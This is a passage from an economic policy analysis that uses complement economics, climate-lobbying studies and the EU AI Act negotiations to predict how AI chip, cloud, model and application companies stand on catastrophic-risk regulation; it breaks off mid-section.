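# How a firm's place in the AI supply chain predicts its stance on catastrophic risk regulation

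## The four layers of the AI industry and the rules in dispute

The AI supply chain has four layers of companies. Chip designers sell processors to cloud providers, which run them in data centers and rent out the computing power. Model developers use that power to train systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and sell access to them. Application builders buy that access and use it to build products, such as a tool that drafts contracts or an agent that answers a bank's customers.

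Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have proposed, and in several cases passed, rules meant to prevent the worst harms AI could cause. Companies throughout the AI supply chain have lobbied on these rules, sometimes on opposing sides. Commercial interests may explain the split, because one layer's costs are another layer's revenue. If so, a company's layer should predict its stance. But executives also have beliefs about the danger, and companies have political allegiances and reputations to protect, so the prediction could easily fail.

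Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study of competition between the United States and China, divides the AI supply chain into eight layers rather than four, adding raw materials, energy, telecom networks and connected devices. The additional layers are useful for studying industrial power. But mining companies, for example, rarely have a view on model testing, and the dispute over catastrophic risk is mostly among firms in the four layers that design, host, train and sell AI.

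### What each layer sells, and who sells it

Nvidia dominates chips. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about double that of a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, was 74.8%. AMD, the nearest rival selling the same type of chip, had data center revenue of $6.7 billion in a quarter reported over the summer, according to Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese press article on Nvidia's competitors.

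Nvidia has about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the processors that do AI's heavy arithmetic, according to Huxiu. Its share of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide at the end of 2025 was lower, at a little over 66%, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Much of the gap probably comes from chips that never reached the open market. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and until recently kept nearly all of them for its own data centers, so they count toward the world's capacity but not toward sales. The capacity figure is therefore the better guide to who controls computing power, though the market figure better reflects how little choice an ordinary buyer has.

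Google's chips, called TPUs, are becoming a rival product. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly every leading AI chip for the designers. For predicting stances, this report treats the designers as the chip layer because they own the product and set its price.

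Cloud providers buy those chips and sell time on them. The market came to $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% in a year, according to figures from the market analyst Synergy Research Group reported in Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Amazon had 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Over the year, Google gained three points and Amazon lost three, while the three firms' combined share slipped from 62% to 61%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each. These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary storage and business software hosting, so they overstate how much of a cloud provider's income depends on AI.

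Ownership of AI chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nvidia earned $60.1 billion, just over half of its latest quarterly revenue, from "hyperscale" customers, the largest data center operators, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing. Several of those customers also design chips to replace Nvidia's.

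The best-known model developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, followed by Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Closed developers keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) private and charge for access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The most capable models of their time, open or closed, are called frontier models.

For their size, model developers buy more than any other firms in the AI supply chain. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the leading AI companies that gave a breakdown spent 54% to 62% of their total on chips and computing time. But the independent developers appear to own or rent only a minority of the world's AI computing capacity. An Epoch AI researcher's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million in operation.

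Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) gives the standard argument for why few firms can stay at the frontier. Training a model has a large one-time cost, while serving each additional customer costs very little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Scarce talent, data and computing power raise the barrier further. They concluded that the market for the best models tends toward natural monopoly, a market one firm can serve more cheaply than several, and expected fierce competition behind the frontier. (The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, disclosed support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon.) The forecast of competition behind the frontier has held up well. Rhodium Group describes companies, including American ones, moving routine work to cheap open-weight models and keeping the expensive frontier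 models for the hardest tasks. The natural monopoly forecast looks too strong so far, since several developers still compete at the top.

Application builders are the most varied layer, ranging from Salesforce, which sells software to sales departments worldwide, to start-ups with a dozen employees and one product. Most pay for models by usage, so the price of access directly affects their costs. Open-weight models give them an alternative if a supplier raises prices or cuts them off. Vipra and Korinek warned that model developers could extend their market power into applications, where they would compete with their own customers. Any company that sells access to its model through an API and also runs a chatbot or a coding tool already competes with customers who build similar products.

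### Firms in more than one layer

A clean test of the theory would need companies that live in one layer each. The largest ones do not.

| Firm | Chips | Cloud (share, Q3 2026) | Models | Applications | Investments and ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs, used in-house and sold | 16% | Gemini | Search, Workspace | Investor in Anthropic and Hugging Face (2023); TPU supplier to Anthropic (2026) |
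| Microsoft | Own designs (Maia) | 19% | Own models and OpenAI's | Office, Copilot | Investor in OpenAI and Inflection AI (2023); about 27% of OpenAI (October 2025); pledge of up to $5 billion to Anthropic (November 2025) |
| Amazon | Trainium | 26% | Nova | Alexa, retail | Investor in Hugging Face (2023) and Anthropic (from September 2023) |
| Meta | Own designs, with Broadcom | A top-five owner of AI computing power | Llama, open-weight | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Rents outside cloud capacity (from late 2025) |
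| xAI | None on general sale | 3%, with SpaceX | Grok | X | Part of SpaceX (2026) |
| Nvidia | Market leader | Supplier to most providers | Nemotron, open-weight | Few | Investor in Inflection AI, Cohere and Hugging Face (2023); pledge of up to $10 billion to Anthropic (November 2025); agreement to buy Hugging Face (November 2026) |

The 2023 entries come from Vipra and Korinek's list of technology companies that had invested in model developers. The later Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia stakes come from the companies' own announcements, and funding rounds since then may have changed their size.

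Google is the extreme case. According to Epoch AI, it held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly on its own chips. It has also begun to earn money directly from the hardware. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in October that sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to growth, as Haranas reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (2026). One of the outside buyers is Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's shipment database, *AI Chip Sales*. Google has also invested in Anthropic and competes with it for customers. A rule that hurts Anthropic could therefore cost Google money as an investor and chip supplier but make it money as a competitor.

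Cloud providers and AI developers had links of this kind before the present boom in chip sales. In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) profiled 25 leading companies and all 300 possible pairs among them, and found that cloud providers and AI labs were linked mostly through partnerships and rarely through acquisitions. Aguirre tentatively suggested that labs wanted secure access to computing power for large training runs, while the big technology companies wanted AI across their products without building all of it themselves.

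The pure model developers are also expanding into other layers. Synergy puts Anthropic's share of the cloud infrastructure market at 2% and OpenAI's at around 1%, and Huxiu reports that both are working on their own chips. Nvidia plans to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish and download open-weight models, which would take the leading chip company into model distribution. These moves weaken any prediction based on a single layer. An analyst can explain almost any position Google takes after the fact by choosing which of its four businesses to cite, so companies that earn most of their income in one layer provide stronger evidence. Nvidia is still one of them, with 93% of its revenue from data centers.

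### Five kinds of rule

Catastrophic risk regulation means rules meant to prevent mass casualties or comparably large harm from AI. The harm may come from misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or from loss of control, when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Rules on copyright, privacy, hiring bias or children's use of chatbots are not catastrophic risk regulation, though companies often discuss both in the same letter.

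The instruments in dispute fall into five kinds, according to what each one acts on.

Duties on model developers are the most familiar. A law may require a company to publish a safety plan, test its models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or admit outside auditors. Lawmakers usually want to spare small firms, so they apply these duties only above a threshold of training computation, developer revenue, or both. The choice of threshold determines which companies must comply, and companies fight over it as hard as over the duties.

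Limits on open weights restrict the release of a model for anyone to download, or set conditions that an open release can hardly meet. Supporters argue that users can strip out a model's safeguards, and that a developer cannot recall the model once thousands of people have copies. Buyers value this permanence. Rhodium Group notes that nobody can revoke a customer's access to an open-weight model, and that this has strengthened calls to keep governments away from open development. A duty that applies to all developers can limit open weights without mentioning them, for instance by requiring a developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model.

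Chip controls restrict who may buy advanced processors. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has tightened and loosened the rules several times since. Officials have defended these controls mainly on grounds of national security and military competition, so they fit the definition of catastrophic risk regulation less closely than a testing law does. They belong in the comparison because they determine who can train a frontier model and directly affect the chip layer's sales. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter after October 2026 assumed no revenue from data center computing chips in China.

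Customer checks would require cloud providers to verify who rents large amounts of computing power, much as banks must identify their depositors, and perhaps to report or refuse some customers. These checks close a gap in chip controls, since a company that cannot import a processor can rent one abroad. Rhodium Group lists limits on remote access to American computing power among the restrictions on China now gaining support.

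The last kind of rule determines which government regulates AI. In the United States the dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. A preemption clause that contains no safety duties can still have more effect than any testing requirement, because it can void duties that states have already passed. A company's view of preemption also depends on what would replace the state laws, since "one national standard" can mean strict federal regulation or none.

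Some measures fall into more than one of these categories. Rhodium Group recounts how Anthropic shut off its Fable 5 model days after launch, when someone found a way around its safeguards and an export control cut off all users. Washington also uses export controls on chips, but this one applied to a closed model and burdened its developer, so it counts as a duty on model developers.

### Reading a company's stance

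Three kinds of public record show where companies stand.

US law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report each quarter how much they spent and which bills and issues they raised. The European Union keeps a register with yearly spending estimates. Companies do not have to state on the US forms which side they took, so these filings are better evidence of which issues a company paid attention to than of its position on them.

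Companies write comment letters when a government invites responses to a draft rule. They sign the letters, address particular clauses and often propose replacement wording, which makes their positions much easier to identify. They also write such letters to legislators and governors about pending bills.

Policy statements include everything else a company publishes in its own name about a rule, such as blog posts, white papers and legislative testimony. They reach the widest audience and are the easiest to make, and a company can use one to endorse "sensible regulation" without committing itself to any bill. Only statements about an identifiable rule or proposal are useful here.

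Based on these records, each company receives one of four codes on each rule. "Support" means it asked for the rule's adoption or endorsed the text as it stood. "Oppose" means it asked officials to reject, veto or withdraw the rule. "Support if amended" means it named changes and said, or clearly implied, that it would back the rule with them. If those changes would remove the rule's central duty, the code is "oppose", regardless of the letter's tone. "Silent" means the company took no position in any public document. A silent company is not necessarily neutral, since it may prefer to lobby in private. Because bills change, each code applies to the version the company was writing about, and a company that switches sides after an amendment gets a code for each version.

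A company's own document determines how its stance is coded wherever one exists. If there is none, a trade association's position may be used instead, but it must be labeled as the association's, because associations often have members in several layers. A letter from a group that includes Google, Nvidia and a hundred software firms may reflect a compromise, or the wishes of whichever member cared most, and it cannot show that any one of them would have written the same thing alone.

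## What complement economics predicts for each layer

Testing whether a company's layer predicts its stance requires making the prediction before reading the company's letters, and the economics of complements offers a way to make it. Two products are complements when buyers use them together, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Cars and fuel are complements, and so are AI chips and AI models. A bank that wants an AI agent pays for a processor, a data center, a model and an application, mostly through a single bill from its supplier, and cares about the total price.

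### The complements model

Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out in 1838 what happens when each complement has only one seller. Shapiro (2001), in *Navigating the Patent Thicket*, retells Cournot's example of a brass maker who must buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. Brass costs more than it would if one firm sold both metals, but the two monopolists together earn less than that firm would. This is because each monopolist keeps all the extra revenue from raising its own price, while the lost sales hurt both. Charles Ellet independently analyzed the same problem in 1839 for a canal whose stretches had different owners, each charging a toll. Amir and Gama (2025), in *On Cournot's theory of oligopoly with perfect complements*, prove that such a market has exactly one set of equilibrium prices under fairly mild conditions, which the example below meets.

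Suppose that n firms each control one layer of the AI supply chain and have no production costs, and that a customer needs one unit from each firm. Customers buy Q = a − P units, where P is the sum of the firms' prices and a is the total price at which nobody buys. A firm that charges p earns p × (a − P). If it raises its price by a dollar, it gains a dollar on each of the a − P units it sells and loses one sale worth p, so its profit is highest when p = a − P. All n firms therefore charge a/(n + 1), and each sells a/(n + 1) units for a profit of (a/(n + 1))².

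With a = 100 and n = 4, each firm charges 20, so customers pay 80 per unit and buy 20 units, and each firm earns 400. A single owner of all four layers would charge 50, sell 50 units and earn 2,500, compared with 1,600 for the four firms combined.

Now suppose a rule adds a cost of t to every unit sold. Each firm chooses its margin (its price minus any cost it pays itself) just as it chose its price before, except that the most customers will pay toward all the firms' margins combined falls from a to a − t. Profit per firm becomes ((a − t)/(n + 1))². A cost of 10 lowers it from 400 to 324.

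If anyone can download a free open-weight model as good as the closed one, competition pushes the model layer's margin to zero, and only the other three layers earn a profit. Each of them then earns (100/4)², or 625.

| Model layer | Regulatory cost per unit | Total price | Units sold | Closed developer's profit | Profit of each other layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One closed developer | 0 | 80 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
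| One closed developer | 10 | 82 | 18 | 324 | 324 |
| Open competition | 0 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 625 |
| Open competition | 10 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 506 |

A safety rule that costs 10 per unit and also drives open-weight rivals out of the market would raise the closed developer's earnings from 0 to 324. The chip designer, the cloud provider and the application builder would each fall from 625 to 324. Most of their loss comes from the missing competition, since they would each earn 506 if the rule cost the same but open rivals stayed in the market. These three firms would therefore prefer a rule that costs 27 per unit but keeps open models in the market.

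A margin of zero is an extreme case, because a frontier model is better than the free ones for some work and its developer can charge for the difference. If open-weight models instead keep the developer from charging more than 8, it earns 184 and the other layers earn 529 each, so the rule still helps the developer and hurts everyone else. But a developer that can already charge more than about 15 would lose from the rule, because the rule's cost would exceed the gain from having no rivals. Closed developers should therefore favor limits on open-weight models more strongly as those models catch up with their own.

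The model leaves out a lot. Real layers have several sellers, although Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% suggests that the chip layer is close to having one. Customers can also partly substitute between layers, for example by using a more efficient AI model that needs fewer chips. Shapiro similarly notes that patent owners can charge little when manufacturers can easily design around their patents. These complications change how much each layer gains or loses, but are less likely to change which layers gain and which lose. In the model, removing competition from one layer hurts the others however many layers there are.

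### Making a neighbor's product cheap

Business writers call the strategy behind that jump from 400 to 625 "commoditizing a complement." Joel Spolsky, a programmer and software company founder, popularized it in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002). He advised companies to want their complements to sell at the lowest price competition can sustain. IBM, for example, published the technical details of its personal computer so that many firms could make memory cards for it. Microsoft kept the right to license its operating system to IBM's competitors, and the cheap, interchangeable computers that followed raised demand for the operating system. Spolsky explained corporate spending on open-source software the same way. He argued that IBM paid programmers to write free software because it was becoming a consulting company, and consulting is a complement of business software.

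Nvidia's release of open-weight models and its plan to buy Hugging Face both fit this pattern. The more good free models there are, the more customers have a use for its processors.

Spolsky hand-picked his cases and inferred the companies' motives from the outside, though he was candid about the weak cases. Netscape, for example, may have released its browser as open source more because programmers liked the idea than because of any strategy. His most useful case is Sun Microsystems, because it shows that a theory of commercial interest has to allow for companies that misjudge theirs. Sun sold computers, but it promoted Java, which let the same program run on any manufacturer's machine and so made computers easier to swap for one another. Spolsky attributed this to hatred of Microsoft.

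He also thought that software firms could commoditize hardware far more easily than hardware firms could commoditize software, because users hate to give up programs they know. Switching between AI models is probably easier than switching programs, at least for an application builder that uses the models through an API and can send its requests to another supplier.

For AI developers, open-weight competition looks like the problem David Teece described in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). Teece argued that when rivals can easily copy an invention, much of the profit goes to whoever owns the other assets needed to bring it to market, such as factories or distribution networks. In AI, those assets include chips and data centers. A developer can respond by moving into the neighboring layers, as OpenAI and Anthropic are doing with their chip projects, or by trying to make copying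 harder, which limits on open weights would do.

A firm does not always benefit from cheaper complements, however. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) modeled one developer selling to two competing application builders, such as two makers of legal assistants. The developer sets one price for fine-tuning (further training on a builder's own data) and another for each query. The builders then decide how much data to prepare and submit, which determines the quality of their products, and compete on price. Unlike Cournot's zinc seller, each builder helps make the product it sells, and will invest less in quality if price competition leaves too little margin.

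This feature leads to results that the simple model does not predict. Tougher price competition among the builders can reduce the developer's profit and raise the builders', because the developer responds by charging less for fine-tuning. Tougher competition on quality always raises the developer's profit and lowers the builders'. Falling computing costs raise the developer's profit but may lower the builders'. So cheaper chips do not necessarily benefit an application builder, or cheaper applications a developer.

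Qian and colleagues found that promoting price competition helps consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while subsidizing computing helps them only when both are fairly cheap. They did not study safety rules, and their model has only one developer, so no rule in it can drive out a competitor.

### Who pays and who is regulated

In the complements model, a regulatory cost of 10 per unit leaves each firm with a profit of 324, whichever layer the law imposes it on. If the cost falls on the model developer, the developer raises its price from 20 to 28, and the other three firms cut theirs from 20 to 18 because the higher total price reduces demand. The total price is then 82, and every firm has a margin of 18. If the cost falls on the cloud provider instead, the cloud provider charges 28, the developer charges 18, and every firm's profit stays the same.

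The result does not depend on straight-line demand. A firm's profit is its margin multiplied by the number of units sold, and sales depend on the sum of all the firms' margins and costs, so profit does not depend on which firm pays a given cost. Amir and Gama work through a case with a different demand curve, in which each firm adds a fixed markup to its own cost whatever the others charge. Customers then pay the whole regulatory cost, compared with only 2 of the 10 in the example above, but the firms' profits are still equal and still depend only on total cost.

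Companies nevertheless fight hard over whom a law should regulate, as model developers and their customers did over the EU's AI Act. If they understand their own interests, they must be fighting over something other than a per-unit cost.

One candidate is fixed costs. Most duties on model developers, such as writing a safety plan or testing a model before release, are largely fixed costs. An annual audit, for example, costs about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The developer cannot recover this cost by raising its price, because it already charges the most profitable price. An audit costing 50 would therefore leave the developer with 350 and every other layer with its full 400.

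The company that the law holds liable for an AI catastrophe would also probably carry most of the risk itself. A mass-casualty incident could lead to claims larger than the company's own value. If it could insure against them at a fair premium, the premium would behave like a per-unit cost and spread along the supply chain. But insurers have almost no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a premium.

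Contracts can also keep a company from passing on a cost. A cloud provider that has promised computing power at a fixed price for several years cannot raise that price to cover customer checks until the contract ends. Economists call this incomplete pass-through, and it gives a company a good reason to want the duty placed on someone else. The same thing happens when a company's direct competitors don't bear the cost, since it would lose customers if it alone raised its price.

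### Raising rivals' costs within a layer

Some firms competing within a layer may welcome a regulatory burden. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, in particular to keep new firms out. Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), showed that a firm can profit from a burden that also falls on itself if the burden on its competitors raises the market price by more than the firm's own costs rise. Vipra and Korinek applied this worry to AI, listing strategic lobbying and predatory pricing among the ways leading developers might deter new competitors.

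Kennard's study of climate policy, *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), models two firms that sell the same product and each choose how much to produce, under a regulation that raises their costs by different amounts. In this model, a firm gains from the regulation only if its added cost is less than half of its competitor's. With a smaller advantage, the market share it wins does not make up for the added cost.

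To illustrate the threshold, suppose two developers with no costs before regulation compete for customers who will pay at most 100 per unit, and each earns 1,111. A rule that adds 4 to the better-prepared developer's unit cost and 10 to its competitor's raises the better-prepared developer's profit to 1,156 and cuts its competitor's to 784. If the rule added 6 instead of 4, the better-prepared developer's profit would fall to 1,067, and it should oppose the rule.

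The better-prepared firm needs a larger cost advantage to gain from the rule when some competitors escape it. Kennard extended the model to foreign firms beyond the regulator's reach, and one such competitor raises the required advantage from twofold to threefold. In the example, if a third developer pays nothing to comply, the rule lowers the better-prepared firm's profit from 625 to 600 instead of raising it.

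Exempt competitors are common in AI. Legislators deliberately exempt smaller developers, and a law in California or Brussels has little effect on an open-weight model that a Chinese company has already published. A large closed developer that backed regulation to burden its rivals would therefore have to ask for low thresholds and for rules that reach open-weight models. If it asks legislators to exempt smaller companies, it gives up much of the commercial advantage this theory attributes to it.

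Even a well-founded prediction of a firm's stance doesn't show whether the firm is sincere. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is named for two groups that supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, Baptists on moral grounds and bootleggers because closed shops were good for business. A single AI company may have both motives, with executives who fear a catastrophe and shareholders who would gain from the rule meant to prevent it.

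### Predicted stances

The table below applies the theory to the five kinds of rule, using the company stance codes set out earlier. It assumes that the companies are American and that the duties exempt smaller developers. A (D) marks a discriminating prediction, one that puts layers on different sides, so that the record can count against it.

| Kind of rule | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
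|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on model developers | Silent | Silent | Oppose (D) | Support (D) |
| Limits on open weights | Oppose (D) | Oppose (D) | Closed developers: support (D). Open-weight developers: oppose | Oppose (D) |
| Chip controls | Oppose (D) | Support (D) | Support (D) | Silent |
| Customer checks | Oppose (D) | Oppose (D) | Support (D) | Silent |
| Preemption with no federal duties | Support | Support | Support | Support |

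Duties on model developers are mostly fixed costs, which barely affect chip designers and cloud providers. Complement economics predicts that application builders will support these duties, because the work and the liability then stay with their supplier. It predicts that developers will oppose them, except any developer whose costs are less than half its rivals'. An analyst could use that exception to excuse almost any stance, so it should count only when there is evidence of relative costs independent of the stance itself.

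If a duty raises the cost of every query or delays new models by months, chip designers and cloud providers lose sales, so complement economics predicts that they will oppose it instead of staying silent.

The predictions on open weights follow directly from the economic model. They are also the most likely to change over time, because a closed developer's gain depends on how close open-weight competitors are to matching it.

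Chip controls take customers away from chip designers. American cloud providers and developers benefit as long as chips are scarce, because they can buy the processors that Nvidia cannot sell in China, and their Chinese competitors have less computing power. A cloud provider can be expected to oppose the controls if they also restrict the data centers it runs abroad. Controls may help application builders by making computing cheaper at home, but may also hurt them by slowing the Chinese laboratories that publish cheap open-weight models.

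Customer checks cost cloud providers money and drive away some of their customers. The largest providers could be an exception, because they already have compliance departments and may be able to check customers for less than half of what it costs a small competitor. Chip designers lose too, because a data center with fewer renters needs fewer processors. The checks also close a gap in chip controls, so American developers can be expected to support them for much the same reason they support the controls.

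Every layer gains from preemption that removes state duties without replacing them. Support from the whole industry would fit both the theory and a general dislike of regulation, so the prediction in this row can't distinguish between them. A preemption bill that adds federal duties needs a separate prediction, based on what those duties are and whom they cover.

Twelve of the twenty cells contain a discriminating prediction. The five cells where the theory predicts that a company will support a restriction would provide the best evidence, because anyone who assumes that companies simply dislike regulation would predict opposition. Predictions of silence would provide the weakest evidence, since most companies are silent about most bills.

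### Companies with profits in several layers

For an integrated company, an analyst can take operating profit by business line from the company's accounts, estimate how the rule would affect each line, and add up the effects, weighted by profit. Profit is a better weight than revenue because a large business with thin margins has little profit to lose. Young developers often report losses, so the analyst will have to use revenue for them. The analyst should set the weights before looking at the company's stance.

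Nvidia's stance is simple to predict because nearly all of its revenue comes from data centers. Meta earns almost all of its money from advertising on its own applications, so an AI model is mainly an input for it, and it has reason to want models to be cheap. Complement economics therefore predicts that Meta will oppose limits on open weights even when it has a strong model of its own. Google also earns most of its profit from advertising, but it has large businesses in the other layers, so its stance is harder to predict.

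In the complements model, a company that controls both the cloud layer and a closed model has much less reason than an independent developer to want limits on open weights. It sets one price for the two together, so the market behaves as if it had three firms. Without a regulatory cost, it earns 625 whether or not open-weight models exist, because it can recover through cloud fees whatever free competitors stop it from charging for the model. A rule that removed those competitors but added a cost of 10 per unit would reduce its profit to 506. In practice, no company controls the whole cloud market. Google has 16% of it and could recover only part of the lost margin, so its interest should lie somewhere between those of the integrated company and an independent developer.

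In the model, a cloud provider would earn more with the rule than without it only if it owned more than 90% of the closed developer, assuming that the investment did not affect what the provider charges for cloud services. With a 27% stake, roughly Microsoft's share of OpenAI in October 2025, it would earn 411 from cloud services and the stake together if the rule passed, and 625 from cloud services alone if it did not.

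### Evidence from climate policy and the chip industry

Political scientists have tested similar ideas in other industries. The closest parallel is climate policy, where companies also depend on one another for supplies and face costly rules against a large and disputed danger.

Kennard studied lobbying on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a 2009 bill that would have capped carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. It passed the House but stalled in the Senate. The full data set covered 8,216 publicly traded companies in 276 industries, though missing data reduced the two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 observations. Kennard counted a company as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying on the bill and publicly backed it. To estimate how much the bill would cost a company's competitors, Kennard measured how many of them were in areas with coal reserves or above-median use of coal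 power.

Companies whose competitors were one standard deviation more exposed than average were about 70% more likely, relative to the base rate, to lobby for the bill. The carbon intensity of a company's own area had little relation to whether it did so. We would expect this if companies care more about their costs relative to their competitors' than about the costs themselves. Kennard describes the estimates as purely correlational, and a company's address only roughly indicates its energy costs.

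The aluminum industry illustrates the mechanism. Alcoa powered nearly 70% of its smelting with hydroelectricity under long-term contracts, and it campaigned for the bill. Its competitor Noranda ran a single smelter on electricity from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico. Both companies sold the same metal, so a theory based on industry alone would have predicted that they would take the same side.

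Investors also appear to have expected some companies to benefit. Kennard found that manufacturers' share prices did worse than predicted on average after the House vote, but in many industries a minority of companies did better than predicted.

*Supply chain linkages and the extended carbon coalition* (Cory, Lerner and Osgood, 2021) examines links along the supply chain rather than within industries. Its data cover more than 80 public coalitions on climate policy with over 13,000 members (summarized in Cory, Lerner and Osgood, 2020), and 27 of those coalitions opposed climate action. Most of the opposing companies and associations had no business in the industries that emit the most carbon or use the most electricity. But companies that bought from or sold to heavy emitters were much more likely than others to join an opposing coalition. A carbon tax on aluminum smelters, for instance, would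 raise costs for companies that use aluminum and reduce sales for companies that mine bauxite, the ore used to make aluminum.

The coalition of opponents, including connected companies, accounted for 66% of all American lobbying on climate policy. That figure covers all of the opponents' climate lobbying, some of which may have aimed to shape bills rather than block them.

These findings match the result that a per-unit cost hurts every layer, whoever pays it. But most duties on model developers impose fixed costs, whereas a carbon price is a per-unit cost. The climate evidence therefore supports the predictions about chip controls and customer checks, which reduce sales directly, more strongly than those about testing and reporting duties.

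*American Firm Response to U.S.-China Technological Competition* (Leung, 2023) comes closest to the AI industry. Leung examined the 30 largest publicly traded American semiconductor companies after two events in 2022. In August, President Joe Biden signed a law offering $52 billion in subsidies for domestic chip production and research, and in October the government restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Ten of the companies both design and manufacture chips, as Intel does. Eleven others, including Nvidia and AMD, only design them. Leung expected the manufacturers to worry less about losing trade with China, since they could collect the subsidies. They also had less to lose, because they got an average of 26% of their revenue from China, compared with 48% for the companies that only design chips.

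Leung analyzed 145 financial reports filed in 2022 and 2023, which contained 2,869 mentions of China and 935 of export controls. The study compared the language around these mentions using word embedding, a statistical method that represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words used in similar contexts. Around mentions of China, the manufacturers' language was less similar to words such as "risk" and "adverse" than that of the other companies, most of which only design chips. Manufacturers that had announced new investments differed the most. But the two groups discussed export controls in nearly the same way.

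That last result matters most here because the export controls were the actual rule. A company's position in the industry predicted its general sentiment about China much better than its language about the policy. The difference in sentiment could also have another explanation, since much of the manufacturers' distinctive language concerned lawsuits, such as patent claims against Micron's Chinese subsidiaries, and companies describe lawsuits in different words from those they use to warn about lost sales. Leung also acknowledges that what companies say in financial reports may not reflect what they do. Comment letters and lobbying on a specific rule provide a stronger test.

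All these studies observe companies at roughly one point in time, but companies' positions can change. Xcel Energy, the largest electric utility in Colorado, opposed a state requirement for renewable power in 2004. It then found that the requirement burdened competitors with older natural gas plants more, and by 2007 it was campaigning for a stricter version. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, argue that most research on business and climate policy has been too static, and that companies can move from opposing regulation to supporting it over several rounds of policymaking. Predictions about AI companies should also allow for such changes, because a company that has already built a testing program to satisfy one law has less to fear from the next, and may want its competitors to bear the same expense.

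Companies may also follow one another for reasons unrelated to their costs. In *Across the Boards*, Lerner and Osgood argue that a board's decision to engage constructively on climate depends partly on what other companies have chosen and experienced, which directors learn by sitting on several boards. The same could happen in AI, where a chip designer, a cloud provider and a developer may share investors and directors even though their profits depend on different rules.

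## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

While drafting the AI Act, European lawmakers had to decide whether responsibility for the risks of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, should fall on the developer that trained it or on the companies that built products with it. Both groups told lawmakers what they wanted, which makes the debate an unusually direct test of the theory. If the theory is right, each group should have wanted the duties to fall on the other.

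### Developer or deployer

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. Chatbots faced light transparency rules. A system that screened job applicants or helped run a power grid was "high-risk," and its maker had to complete a conformity assessment (a check against the law's requirements) before selling it. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because the same model can both write a poem and rank job applicants. The Commission at first saw no need to mention them, because the law would already cover any high-risk product built on one.

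That left the product's maker responsible for a model it had not trained. In 2022 France proposed that the model's developer carry out an assessment too. France was then chairing the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws. According to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), the Council agreed in December 2022 that some requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to work out the details at least a year and a half later.

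ChatGPT's success made the delay harder to defend. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for all developers of "foundation models," which others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to show regulators how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then began closed negotiations on a final text.

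### What the model developers asked for

Many of the companies' lobbying papers became public through freedom of information requests by Corporate Europe Observatory, the Brussels campaign group that published Schyns's report. The group opposes corporate influence on EU policy and its commentary is openly hostile, but the passages it quotes show the companies' positions well enough.

Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves, and that their developers would find some of the Act's requirements "difficult or impossible to meet in practice." Marian Croak, a Google vice president, had already argued publicly that the companies that adapt a model to a specific task should be responsible for compliance. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, the next chair of the Council, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI, arguing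 that nobody can meet the requirements for high-risk uses without knowing what a tool is for.

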